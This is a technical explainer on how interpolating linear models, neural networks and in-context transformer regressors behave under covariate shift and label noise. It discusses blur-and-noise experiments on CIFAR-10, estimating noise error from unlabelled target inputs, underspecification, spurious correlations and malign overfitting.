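Blurring the images improved predictions because it averages away much of the label noise that the interpolator stores in fine detail. Apart from rounding, blurring multiplies an image x by a fixed matrix B, and (Bx)ᵀβ̂ = xᵀ(Bᵀβ̂), so predictions on blurred images are the same as predictions on unaltered images from a model with blurred coefficients. Blurring the coefficients after training would therefore have given the same improvement on the unaltered images, which suggests that overfitting was not benign there.

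Independent noise of variance s² in every pixel adds s²‖β̂‖² to the expected squared error, so it does more harm when the coefficients are large. With more training images the coefficients grow, because the interpolator has to fit more labels with the same 3,072 numbers. At severity 3 and with no flipped labels, Mallinar and colleagues report these average errors:

| Training images | Blurred test images | Noisy test images | Difference |
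|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25.2% | 31.3% | 6.1 points |
| 2,000 | 30.3% | 46.7% | 16.4 points |

With 2,000 training images instead of 500, the model is worse on both test sets and close to guessing on the noisy one. The number of coefficients was the same throughout, so the comparison shows the harm of approaching the interpolation threshold at 3,072 images, although Mallinar and colleagues take it as evidence that overparameterization improves robustness. If all source variances were 1, the noise in the coefficients would add up to v² n/(d − n), which is 0.19 v² for 500 images and 1.9 v² for 2,000. The formula is relevant even without flipped labels, because no linear function of the pixels separates dogs from trucks perfectly, and the interpolator fits the remainder as if it were noise.

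Past the threshold, with 5,000 to 10,000 training images, the linear model no longer interpolated, and more data improved its accuracy. Its predictions on noisy images were still close to guessing.

### Blur and noise together

Blur alone is predicted to have the same effect at any sample size, and so is noise alone. A sharper test uses a shift that lowers the head variances and raises the tail variances, which should help a severely overparameterized model and hurt a mildly overparameterized one. Mallinar and colleagues created such shifts by applying both blur and noise to the test images, with noise first in one series and blur first in another. The interpolator did better on the altered images than on the originals when trained on 500 images, but worse when trained on 2,000, even in a case where blurring had removed most of the added noise.

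They also built the opposite shift by adding noise to the 200 highest-variance directions of the blurred images. Error was higher than on unaltered images with 500 training images, but lower with 2,000. The added noise cannot have helped a linear model, so the improvement with 2,000 came from the blur. The altered images had higher total variance than the originals, which shows that total variance alone doesn't predict whether a shift is harmful.

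In the main text, Mallinar and colleagues call n = 500 mildly overparameterized and n = 2,000 severely overparameterized. In the captions they use the labels the other way round, and the captions agree with their definition. Overparameterization is severe when the head's noise term k/n exceeds the tail's term n/R_k. With k = 200, the tail has 2,872 directions, so R_k cannot be larger than that:

| Training images | Head term, k/n | Tail term, n/R_k |
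|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.40 | at least 0.17 |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | at least 0.70 |

The larger sample must be in the mild regime. The smaller one is in the severe regime only if R_k exceeds 1,250, which is doubtful for photographs because their variance falls steeply from one direction to the next. However, the point of reversal also depends on the size of the shift, and Mallinar and colleagues chose k by judgement. The experiment therefore confirms that the effect reverses with sample size in the predicted direction, but it doesn't confirm the sample size at which it should reverse.

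### Networks with many inputs and with few

The network experiments used ReLU networks with three fully connected layers and normally distributed inputs. The labels were a linear function of the inputs plus noise with a variance between 0.5 and 2. Mallinar and colleagues trained each network on 200 examples until its squared training error was below 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is close to an exact fit, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They compared inputs of 2,000 dimensions with inputs of 20, and hidden layers of 512 units with layers of 2,048.

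The source variance in direction i was 1/(i · ln³(i + 1)). The two targets used the same formula with the exponent 3 changed to 4, which the theory predicts to be beneficial, or to 2, which it predicts to be harmful. The table shows the target variance divided by the source variance.

| Direction | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Beneficial" target | 1.44 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
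| "Harmful" target | 0.69 | 1.10 | 2.40 | 3.04 | 7.60 |

With 2,000 inputs, the networks matched the predictions for linear models, with lower error on the first target and higher error on the second. With 20 inputs, both shifts raised the error, although the second, "harmful" shift still raised it more. The width of the hidden layers did not affect either pattern.

For ordinary least squares on the same 20 inputs, the "beneficial" shift would have lowered the error and the "harmful" shift would have raised it, because the error is proportional to the average ratio, which is 0.51 for the first target and 2.27 for the second. The 20-input networks therefore resembled neither an interpolating linear model nor a classical one.

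No linear function of 20 inputs can fit 200 noisy labels, so these networks had to fit them with a nonlinear function. Such a function can make large errors outside the range of its training data, and the "beneficial" target extends further outside that range. With 20 inputs, the first direction accounts for 81 percent of the source variance, and this target raises the variance in that direction by 44 percent. This may be why even the milder shift was harmful, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. With 2,000 inputs, a linear function can fit every label. Mallinar and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that gradient descent tends to produce nearly linear decision boundaries in two-layer networks when inputs far outnumber examples.

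A second experiment, with 400 examples, hidden layers of 2,048 units and ten head directions, gave similar results. One target distribution doubled the head variances and cut the tail variances to a tenth, while the other cut the head variances to a tenth and doubled the tail variances. With 4,000 inputs, the first shift helped and the second hurt, as the theory predicts for mild overparameterization. With 200 inputs, the first shift brought no clear benefit, although it would have cut the error of least squares to about a fifth.

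Mallinar and colleagues also trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with between 10 and 90 percent of the labels flipped. Blur and noise both reduced its accuracy, and noise reduced it more. Noise was therefore more harmful than blur, as predicted, but blur did not improve accuracy as predicted and as it had for the linear interpolator. The result matches that of the 20-input networks, although photographs differ from the synthetic data in many other ways.

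### Input dimension and parameter count

Unlike linear regression, a neural network can have more parameters without having more inputs. A three-layer network with 20 inputs and hidden layers of 2,048 units has about 4.2 million weights, while one with 2,000 inputs and hidden layers of 512 units has about 1.3 million. Both have far more weights than they need to fit 200 examples, but in these experiments only the network with 2,000 inputs behaved as the linear theory predicts.

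ResNet18 has about 11.7 million parameters, or 234 for every CIFAR-10 training image. But the training set also has 16 images for every input dimension, so the data are not high-dimensional in the sense the linear theory requires. Mallinar and colleagues note that most practical deep learning is of this kind.

Kernel regression shows why extra parameters cannot stand in for extra dimensions. In the 2022 paper that introduced tempered overfitting, Mallinar and colleagues studied the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network. When the inputs lie on a d-dimensional surface, the eigenvalues of this kernel fall like i^(−(d+1)/d). An exact fit to noisy labels then leaves an excess error of

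((d + 1)/d − 1) · v² = v²/d

in the limit of infinite data. With d = 10 this is a tenth of the noise variance. The network already has infinitely many parameters, so no further widening can reduce the error, whereas a tenfold increase in d would cut it tenfold. The Laplace kernel, which measures similarity by an exponential of distance, has the same decay and the same excess error.

*From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) finds a similar change in classifiers, with overfitting shifting gradually from tempered to benign as the input dimension grows. In high dimension, the error on clean test data falls exponentially with the dimension, provided training converges to roughly the widest possible margin. Overfitting can be catastrophic in networks without bias terms, the constants added inside each unit.

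Wider random-features networks did have a smaller gap between source and target error, but their overfitting stayed tempered at every width.

### How trained networks respond to label noise

Earlier evidence suggested that benign overfitting is uncommon in trained networks. For their 2022 paper, Mallinar and colleagues trained a large image classifier to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. They flipped some of the training labels and had the classifier fit the training set exactly. Error on clean test images rose with the share of flipped labels and levelled off above zero as the training set grew. Across their classification experiments, the relation between flipped labels and test error approached a line of slope one, for which they had no explanation. Each additional percentage point of flipped training labels added about one point of test error.

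The effect appeared even in a test where the correct label was the same for every input. The inputs had ten dimensions, and a three-layer network trained to fit its data exactly, including a few wrong labels, made errors on new inputs.

Nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the label of the closest training example, behaves in much the same way. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) cites it as a classical example of tempered overfitting, since with unlimited data its error is at most twice the lowest possible. The paper considers tempered overfitting the more likely outcome in many realistic settings.

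Later theory is consistent with these experiments. *Deep lifts* (2026) gives an upper bound on the error of networks that memorise corrupted labels. If a fixed share of the labels is corrupt, the bound levels off at a value proportional to that share as the number of examples grows. This value also increases with the network's width when the network is much wider than the true function requires. Because this is only an upper bound, it does not show that a wider network actually does worse.

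*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) distinguishes the noise a model stores from the noise it expresses, meaning the noise that affects its predictions on new inputs. Every model that fits noisy labels exactly stores their noise, and overfitting is benign when the model expresses little of it. One learner in the paper returns the memorised label for a training input and, for any new input, takes a majority vote among training examples that share its informative feature. This learner's excess risk is only 0.001.

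How much memorized noise affects a model's predictions depends on the test inputs, so covariate shift can change this effect without changing what the model has stored. If the test inputs were copies of the training inputs, the majority-vote learner would repeat every wrong label. Similarly, the noise in the linear interpolator's tail coefficients has little effect on predictions for the source distribution but a large effect for a target distribution that varies equally in every direction.

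The linear theory's predictions about shifts do not require benign overfitting. Mallinar and colleagues ran simulations with 50 examples and ten head directions, using source spectra that produce benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting. In all three cases, doubling the head variances and cutting the tail variances to a tenth helped in the overparameterized range, and the opposite kind of shift hurt. These effects did not reverse with up to 2,000 input dimensions, although the theory predicts that they will at some higher dimension. The curves began to cross only for the benign spectrum.

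### Which training practices fit noisy labels exactly

All these results apply to models that have fitted the wrong labels in their training data, but models trained in the ordinary way often don't fit them fully. To get ResNet18 to fit the noisy labels, Mallinar and colleagues switched off data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, and weight decay, which acts like a ridge penalty. They explain that fitting the data when 90 percent of the labels are flipped takes a lot of computation, and more with these methods on. Both methods are standard in image classification, so ordinary training makes an exact fit harder, though not impossible.

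Early stopping can prevent it altogether. In one experiment from the 2022 paper, networks learned a constant function from labels with a noise variance of 1. Early in training, their test error came close to the best possible. Once the training error fell below 1, the networks were fitting the noise, and the test error rose until it levelled off. Early stopping also helped image classifiers that had to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart in photographs of house numbers. With it, their error on clean images approached zero as the training set grew, even with many flipped labels, but this did not happen when they were trained to an exact fit.

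| Practice | Does it fit noisy labels exactly? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Many passes with no regularization | Yes, given enough computation | ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 |
| Many passes with augmentation and weight decay | Harder to reach | Reason for switching both off for ResNet18 |
| Early stopping | No | Classifiers of house-number digits |
| A single pass through the data | No | Analysis of linear models by Wu, Zou and colleagues |
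| Three or four passes of fine-tuning | Probably not fully | Byrd and Lipton's tests of BERT |

The last entry is inferred from how slowly BERT's predictions settled in those tests. There is little evidence on the largest models. The 2022 experiments used data sets of moderate size at most, and Mallinar and colleagues left larger ones to future work.

### Transformers that do regression from a prompt

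A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, can also solve a regression problem without changing its weights, which is called in-context regression. The prompt contains labeled examples followed by a new input, the query, and the transformer has to predict the query's label. It is trained on many such prompts, each with its own true coefficients.

Inputs can shift in two ways during in-context learning. In a query shift, the query comes from a different distribution than the examples in its prompt, which corresponds to covariate shift as defined so far. The whole prompt, including the query, can also differ from the prompts used in training, which the in-context literature calls covariate shift. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) shows that a transformer with one simplified attention layer tolerates query shifts when its prompts are long enough, but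 cannot fully tolerate a change in the whole prompt.

Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, derive the size of this failure for simplified transformers in which each of L layers performs one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. If every training prompt has the same input covariance Σ_S, the transformer learns to rescale each step by the inverse of Σ_S. Even a single-layer transformer then has zero error on long prompts with covariance Σ_S and no label noise.

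When the prompt has a different covariance Σ_T, the transformer still rescales by the inverse of Σ_S. If the two covariances share eigenvectors, the formula implies that the fraction of the coefficient missed in direction i is

(1 − τ_i/λ_i)^L,

where τ_i is the variance in the prompt and λ_i the variance in training. The error in that direction is proportional to the square of this fraction. If the variance rises by half, one layer leaves 25 percent of the signal's variance as error and four layers leave 0.4 percent. If it triples, each step overshoots, and the error is 4 times the signal's variance with one layer and 256 times with four. Predicting zero would be better in both cases. For their own numerical test, Bordelon and colleagues rotated the covariance instead of rescaling it, and the error grew with the angle at every depth they tried.

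The transformer fails here because it has learnt a method that works for only one input covariance. Label noise and interpolation do not contribute to the failure. The prompt contains all the information needed, and least squares on the same examples would be exact.

Experiments with ordinary transformers give similar results. *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023) multiplies all inputs by a constant and finds that the transformer tolerates factors from about a third to 2 to some extent, but not much larger ones. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) describes tests by Garg and colleagues in which the variance in the i-th direction was proportional to 1/i², and predictions got worse when there were more than ten input dimensions. The survey also reports that larger, nonlinear transformers can handle randomly varying covariances,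 though it is unclear why.

Training on varied inputs helps transformers handle new input distributions. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gives each training sequence its own covariance, set by one random number between 0 and 2 per input coordinate. This made the transformer more accurate on four new input distributions, including one with four times the usual variance. Bordelon and colleagues find that when training prompts have randomly rotated covariances, the transformer learns a more general form of gradient descent. Additional layers then reduce the error even for very long prompts, because the transformer can no longer rely on one memorised rescaling.

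Benign overfitting can also occur when a transformer learns from examples in its prompt. *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context* (Frei and Vardi, 2024) studies simplified transformers that classify a query from labelled examples, some with flipped labels. In some settings, the transformer reproduces every label in the prompt, including the wrong ones, and still classifies clean test examples almost as well as possible. If it fits the wrong labels using directions in which queries normally vary little, as the linear interpolator does, a shift in the queries along those directions could cause the wrong labels to affect its predictions.

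## What can be checked before a model's inputs change

Suppose the gas company has trained its model on the mild winter and has now received readings from the severe one, but no consumption figures yet. It can already estimate how much error the training noise will cause on the new inputs, because the variance formula for the minimum-norm interpolator contains no labels:

variance = v² · tr(Σ_T Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²X).

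The trace, called the noise factor below, depends only on the training inputs and the target inputs. The bias also depends on the unknown coefficients β, so it can't be computed from the inputs alone.

### Estimating the noise error without target labels

The interpolator's prediction for a new input z is a weighted sum of the n training labels, with weights

a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹Xz.

Label noise therefore adds v² times the sum of the squared weights to the expected squared error at z. The average of that sum over target inputs is the noise factor, and estimating it takes four steps:

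1. Centre and scale the target inputs with the numbers used for the training inputs. Centring them on their own mean would hide a shift in the mean.
2. Compute the weights a for each target input and add up their squares.
3. Average these sums over the target inputs.
4. Do the same for held-out source inputs and compare the two averages.

The source inputs in step 4 must be held out because the interpolator reproduces its training labels. Each training input has a weight of 1 on its own label and 0 on the others, so its sum is always 1. For ridge regression, XXᵀ + γI replaces XXᵀ.

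In the running example, the noise factor is 0.098 on the source and 9.2 on the target that varies equally in every direction. Comparing the two doesn't require knowing v².

The calculation should use the actual training inputs and not just the effective ranks. *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, a 2026 paper on heavy-tailed data, shows that small eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix can dominate the interpolator's risk. Suppose two training inputs in the running example have the same head readings, and the squared distance between their tails is 0.02 instead of the usual 20. The interpolator needs large coefficients to fit two different noisy labels at nearly the same input. These coefficients add about 0.1 to the noise factor on the source and about 100 on the equal-variance target, although Σ_S is unchanged.

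The check also assumes independent label noise. If the noise on successive days has correlation matrix K, aᵀKa replaces the sum of squared weights. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (2024) derives the large-sample risk for correlated training examples, including when the test and training covariances differ.

### How many target inputs the check needs

In the running example, Σ_T has about 50 million distinct entries, which a hundred target inputs cannot determine. But the check needs only one average. For normally distributed target inputs with mean zero, the relative standard error of an estimate from m inputs is

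√(2/(mr)), with r = (tr A)²/tr(A²) and A = Σ_T^(1/2) Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²X Σ_T^(1/2).

Here r counts the directions that share the noise error, much as R_k counts the directions that share the tail variance.

| Inputs | Noise factor | r | Standard error, 1 input | Standard error, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out source | 0.098 | 11 | 43% | 4% |
| Equal variance in every direction | 9.2 | 91 | 15% | 1.5% |
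| Source with one tail variance raised to 1,000 | about 1.0 | 1.2 | 129% | 13% |

A single input from the equal-variance target would usually reveal the problem. When most of the error comes from one direction, a precise estimate takes a few hundred inputs.

Some factors in Tang and colleagues' bounds are much harder to estimate. Their tail bias factor depends on the largest eigenvalue of the target covariance in the tail. That eigenvalue is 1 for the equal-variance target, but the covariance matrix of 100 sampled inputs would have a largest eigenvalue of about 121, so the estimated factor would be about 1,200 when the true one is 10.

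Rare inputs can also distort the estimate. If one target day in a thousand brings an extreme storm, and these storms cause most of the error, a sample of 100 days has a 90 percent chance of containing none. The estimate would then look precise but be far too low.

### What the inputs cannot reveal

A model with a low noise factor can still predict poorly. A model that always predicts zero has a noise factor of zero, and raising the ridge penalty always lowers the factor. In the running example, a penalty of 33 reduces it from 9.2 to about 0.54 on the equal-variance target. A larger penalty would reduce it further but lose more signal, so the noise factor alone is not enough to choose the penalty.

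Estimating the bias requires an assumption about where the signal lies, however much unlabelled target data is available. The training labels carry no information about the component of β orthogonal to every training input, and the target inputs may vary strongly along that component.

In *ROTI-GCV*, Luo, Li and Sur (2024) assume that the training matrix has the same distribution after any rotation of the input space and that the signal is independent of this matrix, so the signal has no preferred direction relative to the data. The training error of ridge regression is then approximately a known combination of the unknown signal strength and noise variance. They compute this error at several penalties, estimate both unknowns by least squares, and use the estimates in a formula for the error on new inputs.

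The new inputs may come from a different distribution, but that distribution must also be rotation-invariant and have the same overall scale. The guarantee covers only positive penalties, so it excludes the interpolator. Luo and colleagues point out that real signals often align with the data's leading eigenvectors, and they extend the method to model this alignment. The running example violates the basic assumptions because its source has ten strong directions, and they carry all the signal.

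### Why held-out source data cannot certify safety

The running example has a noise variance of 0.1 and a squared signal size of 1. We can copy its interpolator and set every tail coefficient in the copy to zero.

| Model | Source excess risk | Excess risk on the equal-variance target |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolator | 0.0204 | 1.02 |
| Same head coefficients, no tail coefficients | 0.0195 | 0.0195 |

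The models' source errors differ by less than 0.001. Because the labels are noisy, it would take about 1,900 held-out examples for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. Even then, the choice between the models would seem to hardly matter.

Estimating the source error more accurately does not show how well a model will do on the target. *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices* (2026) shows that generalized cross-validation has an error of order 1/√n for positive penalties, but it still estimates the risk on the source. Source validation can still lead to a good choice when the signal has no preferred direction or when source and target errors follow a common trend, but source data alone cannot establish that either condition will hold on the target.

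D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with similar error on held-out source data. These models may behave very differently on data from other distributions. Arbitrary choices such as the random seed can determine which model the procedure returns.

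One of their examples uses random-features networks that interpolate noiseless labels. Two networks with independently drawn first layers have nearly the same source error. But for either network, someone who knows its first-layer weights can find a small shift in the input mean that triples its error and hardly affects the other's. This shift is adversarial, so the example shows that a harmful direction exists, but not that an ordinary shift would follow it. Because the labels have no noise, the noise factor would not measure this error.

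D'Amour and colleagues give a genetic example without a chosen shift. Many genetic variants occur in clusters whose members are almost perfectly correlated, so a predictor usually includes one variant from each cluster. Using UK Biobank data, they built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure with different variants from these clusters. All had similar errors on British test data, but their errors varied much more on people the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the predictors' errors on the two groups was only 0.135.

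Low-variance directions are one possible explanation. If two variants each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, their difference has a variance of 0.02. Replacing one variant with the other in the model changes its predictions only in proportion to that difference, so it hardly affects the source error. If the correlation falls to 0.5 in another population, the variance of the difference rises to 1, and the mean squared change in predictions becomes fifty times as large. The relation between genes and eye pressure may also differ between the populations, so this evidence does not isolate the effect of covariate shift.

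### Spurious correlations can cause errors without label noise

Validation on source data can also favour a model that relies on a part of the input that has no effect on the label. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) divide each input into a core part, which determines the label up to noise, and a spurious part, which is only correlated with the core part. In an image of a boat, for example, the boat is the core part and the background, which is often blue, is the spurious part. If boats appear against other backgrounds in the target data, the input distribution changes but the relation between inputs and labels does not.

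One way to measure a model's reliance on the spurious part of an input is to replace the core part with an independent one, such as putting a truck in front of a boat's original background, and compute the covariance between the new prediction and the original label. With no penalty and enough examples for a unique least-squares solution, this covariance is zero on average over the label noise, but adding a ridge penalty generally makes that average nonzero.

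For example, suppose the core and spurious inputs each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and their true coefficients are 1 and 0. With a total penalty of 0.1 per training example, about what the tail supplies in the running example, the average fitted coefficients are 0.81 and 0.14. Ridge regression moves some of the weight to the spurious input because two moderate coefficients have a smaller sum of squares than one large one. The resulting error is 0.014 on the source, but it rises to 0.057 if the correlation disappears and to 0.10 if it changes sign. All of this error is bias, which the noise factor does not measure.

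Their main theorem gives this covariance for large problems. It requires a positive penalty, normally distributed inputs, an input covariance with no extremely large or small eigenvalues, and a sample size proportional to the input dimension. Under further conditions, including uncorrelated core inputs of equal variance and many more examples than dimensions, they prove that the penalty with the lowest source error lies in a range where reliance on the spurious part is positive and increases with the penalty. Tuning the penalty on source data then favours some reliance on the background, because the background helps predict source labels.

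The theorem does not cover the linear minimum-norm interpolator. A second theorem applies to interpolating random-features networks whose width grows somewhat faster than the sample size. It shows that their built-in ridge penalty also governs individual predictions on inputs from a different distribution, so these networks can learn spurious correlations without any explicit penalty. In simulations with 2,000 examples and 800 input variables, a network with the tanh activation learned such a correlation. A network with a nearly linear activation, whose built-in penalty was about a tenth as large, hardly relied on the spurious part.

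### Estimating the total target error

Several methods estimate the whole target error, including the bias, from source labels and unlabelled target inputs. Most depend on the density ratio. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes a compromise that raises the ratio to a power. A smaller power corrects less of the shift but keeps a few examples with large ratios from dominating the estimate.

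*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines reweighting with a model that predicts the loss from the input. The method fits this model to source data, averages its predictions over the target inputs, and corrects the average with reweighted source residuals. The correction still needs source examples that resemble the target, and the running example has none for the equal-variance target.

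For an interpolator, the labelled examples must also be held out from training. An appendix to *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?* (2024) describes an estimator that reweights the losses on the training data, assuming a bounded density ratio and a stable model. An interpolator's squared errors on its training data are all zero, so this estimate would be zero whatever the shift.

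*Risk-Calibrated Balancing for High-Dimensional Causal Extrapolation* (2026) studies a shift in the mean of high-dimensional inputs. In simulations with normally distributed data, its estimated criterion identified the same low-risk settings as the exact risk did. When the shift was small, the risk rose with the ratio of dimensions to target examples, because error in the estimated target mean was no longer negligible.

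The choice of validation method can matter as much as the choice of model. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* cites a 2021 comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in which carefully tuned ordinary training matched most methods designed for new domains once all used the same selection procedure.

### When a linear model is only an approximation

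All of these estimators assume that labels depend on inputs in the same way in the source and target. Even when this holds, the best linear model can change if the true relation is curved, as in the earlier example of the cube. A shift in the mean can also change the best linear model.

Let x be how far the temperature lies below the mild winter's average, in standard deviations, and suppose expected gas consumption is x + 0.2x². In the mild winter, x is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the best-fitting straight line is 0.2 + x. Its mean squared error against the true curve is 0.08. In the severe winter, x has mean 2 and the same variance, and the best-fitting line is −0.6 + 1.8x. The old line's mean squared error rises to 1.36, even though the relation between temperature and expected consumption is the same in both winters.

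Of that error, 0.08 comes from the curvature that no line can fit. The other 1.28 comes from the change in the best line, and in general this part equals

(β_T − β)ᵀ Σ_T (β_T − β),

where β and β_T are the best linear coefficients on the source and target. (The intercept counts as the coefficient of an input that always equals 1.) More source data cannot remove this term, because it only brings the fit closer to β. Patil and colleagues include it in the irreducible error, along with the target's noise variance, because neither depends on the ridge penalty.

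The excess risk can be smaller than this term, however, because the full formula also contains a cross term between the change in coefficients and the signal that the fit misses, which can be negative. The same cross term appears in Mallinar and colleagues' decomposition. For example, if the target coefficients are two thirds of the source coefficients and the model shrinks every coefficient by a third, the two errors cancel.

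The best ridge regression predictor can differ between the source and the target even if the true relation is linear. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example in which a shift in the input mean is enough to change it. A change in input variance has a similar effect. With a penalty of 0.5 per example and unlimited data, ridge regression keeps 67 percent of a coefficient if its input has variance 1 and 89 percent if it has variance 4.

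An analyst can detect some curvature in the source data. In the gas example, the best slope is 0.56 on the milder half of the source days and 1.44 on the colder half, so one line will not fit both winters. An interpolator's training residuals are all zero, so checking for curvature requires held-out data or a smaller model. With hundreds of inputs, there are too many possible curves and interactions to test them all.

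*High-Dimensional Importance-Weighted Information Criteria* (2025) studies a regression method that adds inputs one at a time and uses a weighted criterion to choose when to stop. The method achieves the optimal rate even if the linear model is wrong. If the full linear model is correct and the shift is moderate, the ordinary unweighted criterion is enough.

Checking whether half the households have since installed heat pumps requires target labels, but a few may be enough for a first warning. If the prediction errors are roughly normal, the average squared error on 20 labelled target examples has a relative standard error of about 32 percent. In the running example, 20 examples are easily enough to distinguish the target's total error of 1.12 from the source's 0.12. They aren't enough to identify the cause, because lost signal and a changed relation can both produce an error larger than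 the noise factor predicts.

### When fitting every label prevents a stable classifier

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, study a case where the relation does change. Their training data come from two environments, such as two hospitals, and each label y is 1 or −1. The input is

x = y·μ_c + y·θ·μ_s + noise,

where the core signal μ_c is the same everywhere and the strength θ of the spurious signal μ_s depends on the environment. The best linear classifier points along μ_c + θμ_s, so this is not pure covariate shift. They judge a classifier by its highest error over all θ between −1 and 1.

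They prove that some high-dimensional problems of this kind have three properties, each with at least 99 percent probability:

- A method that does not interpolate achieves any chosen low worst-case error.
- A simple average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, classifies every training example correctly.
- Every classifier learned from the data that separates the training examples by a chosen minimum margin has a worst-case error of at least 1/2, no better than guessing.

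The theorem assumes more than 65 examples from each environment, many more dimensions than examples, and random, unknown signal directions. The first environment has θ = 1, and θ in the second must not be too negative relative to the sample sizes and the margin. The margin must be positive but can be very small. The spurious signal generally has to be stronger than the core signal, though the two can be of similar strength if the second environment has few enough examples.

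The proof relies on high-dimensional noise vectors being nearly orthogonal, which also makes benign overfitting possible. To separate the training examples, a classifier must give enough total weight to the examples from the first environment, which each contain both the core and the spurious signal. If the classifier responds at least as strongly to μ_s as to μ_c, its error reaches 1/2 for some θ. A classifier along μ_c alone would also fit the training data, but no method can reliably find it from so few examples.

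The successful method first fits one classifier to each environment, using part of the data. It then uses the rest to choose weights for combining the two classifiers, requiring positive examples from both environments to have the same average score. If θ is 1 in one environment and −1/2 in the other, weights of 1/2 and 1 cancel the spurious signal and keep the core signal. The second stage learns only these two weights, so it does not interpolate.

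Wald and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other. In low dimensions, five existing methods for learning stable classifiers had better worst-case accuracy than ordinary training. They lost this advantage as the dimension grew and they began to interpolate, but the two-stage method stayed accurate.

They also tested a fairness penalty on Waterbirds, an image dataset in which most water birds appear on water backgrounds and most land birds on land. The penalty was meant to equalise the rate of missed positives across backgrounds. In a single classifier, the penalty stopped working at about 1,000 features, where the classifier began to fit every training label. In the two-stage method, it reduced the gap between backgrounds by an average of 20 percent, regardless of the number of features.
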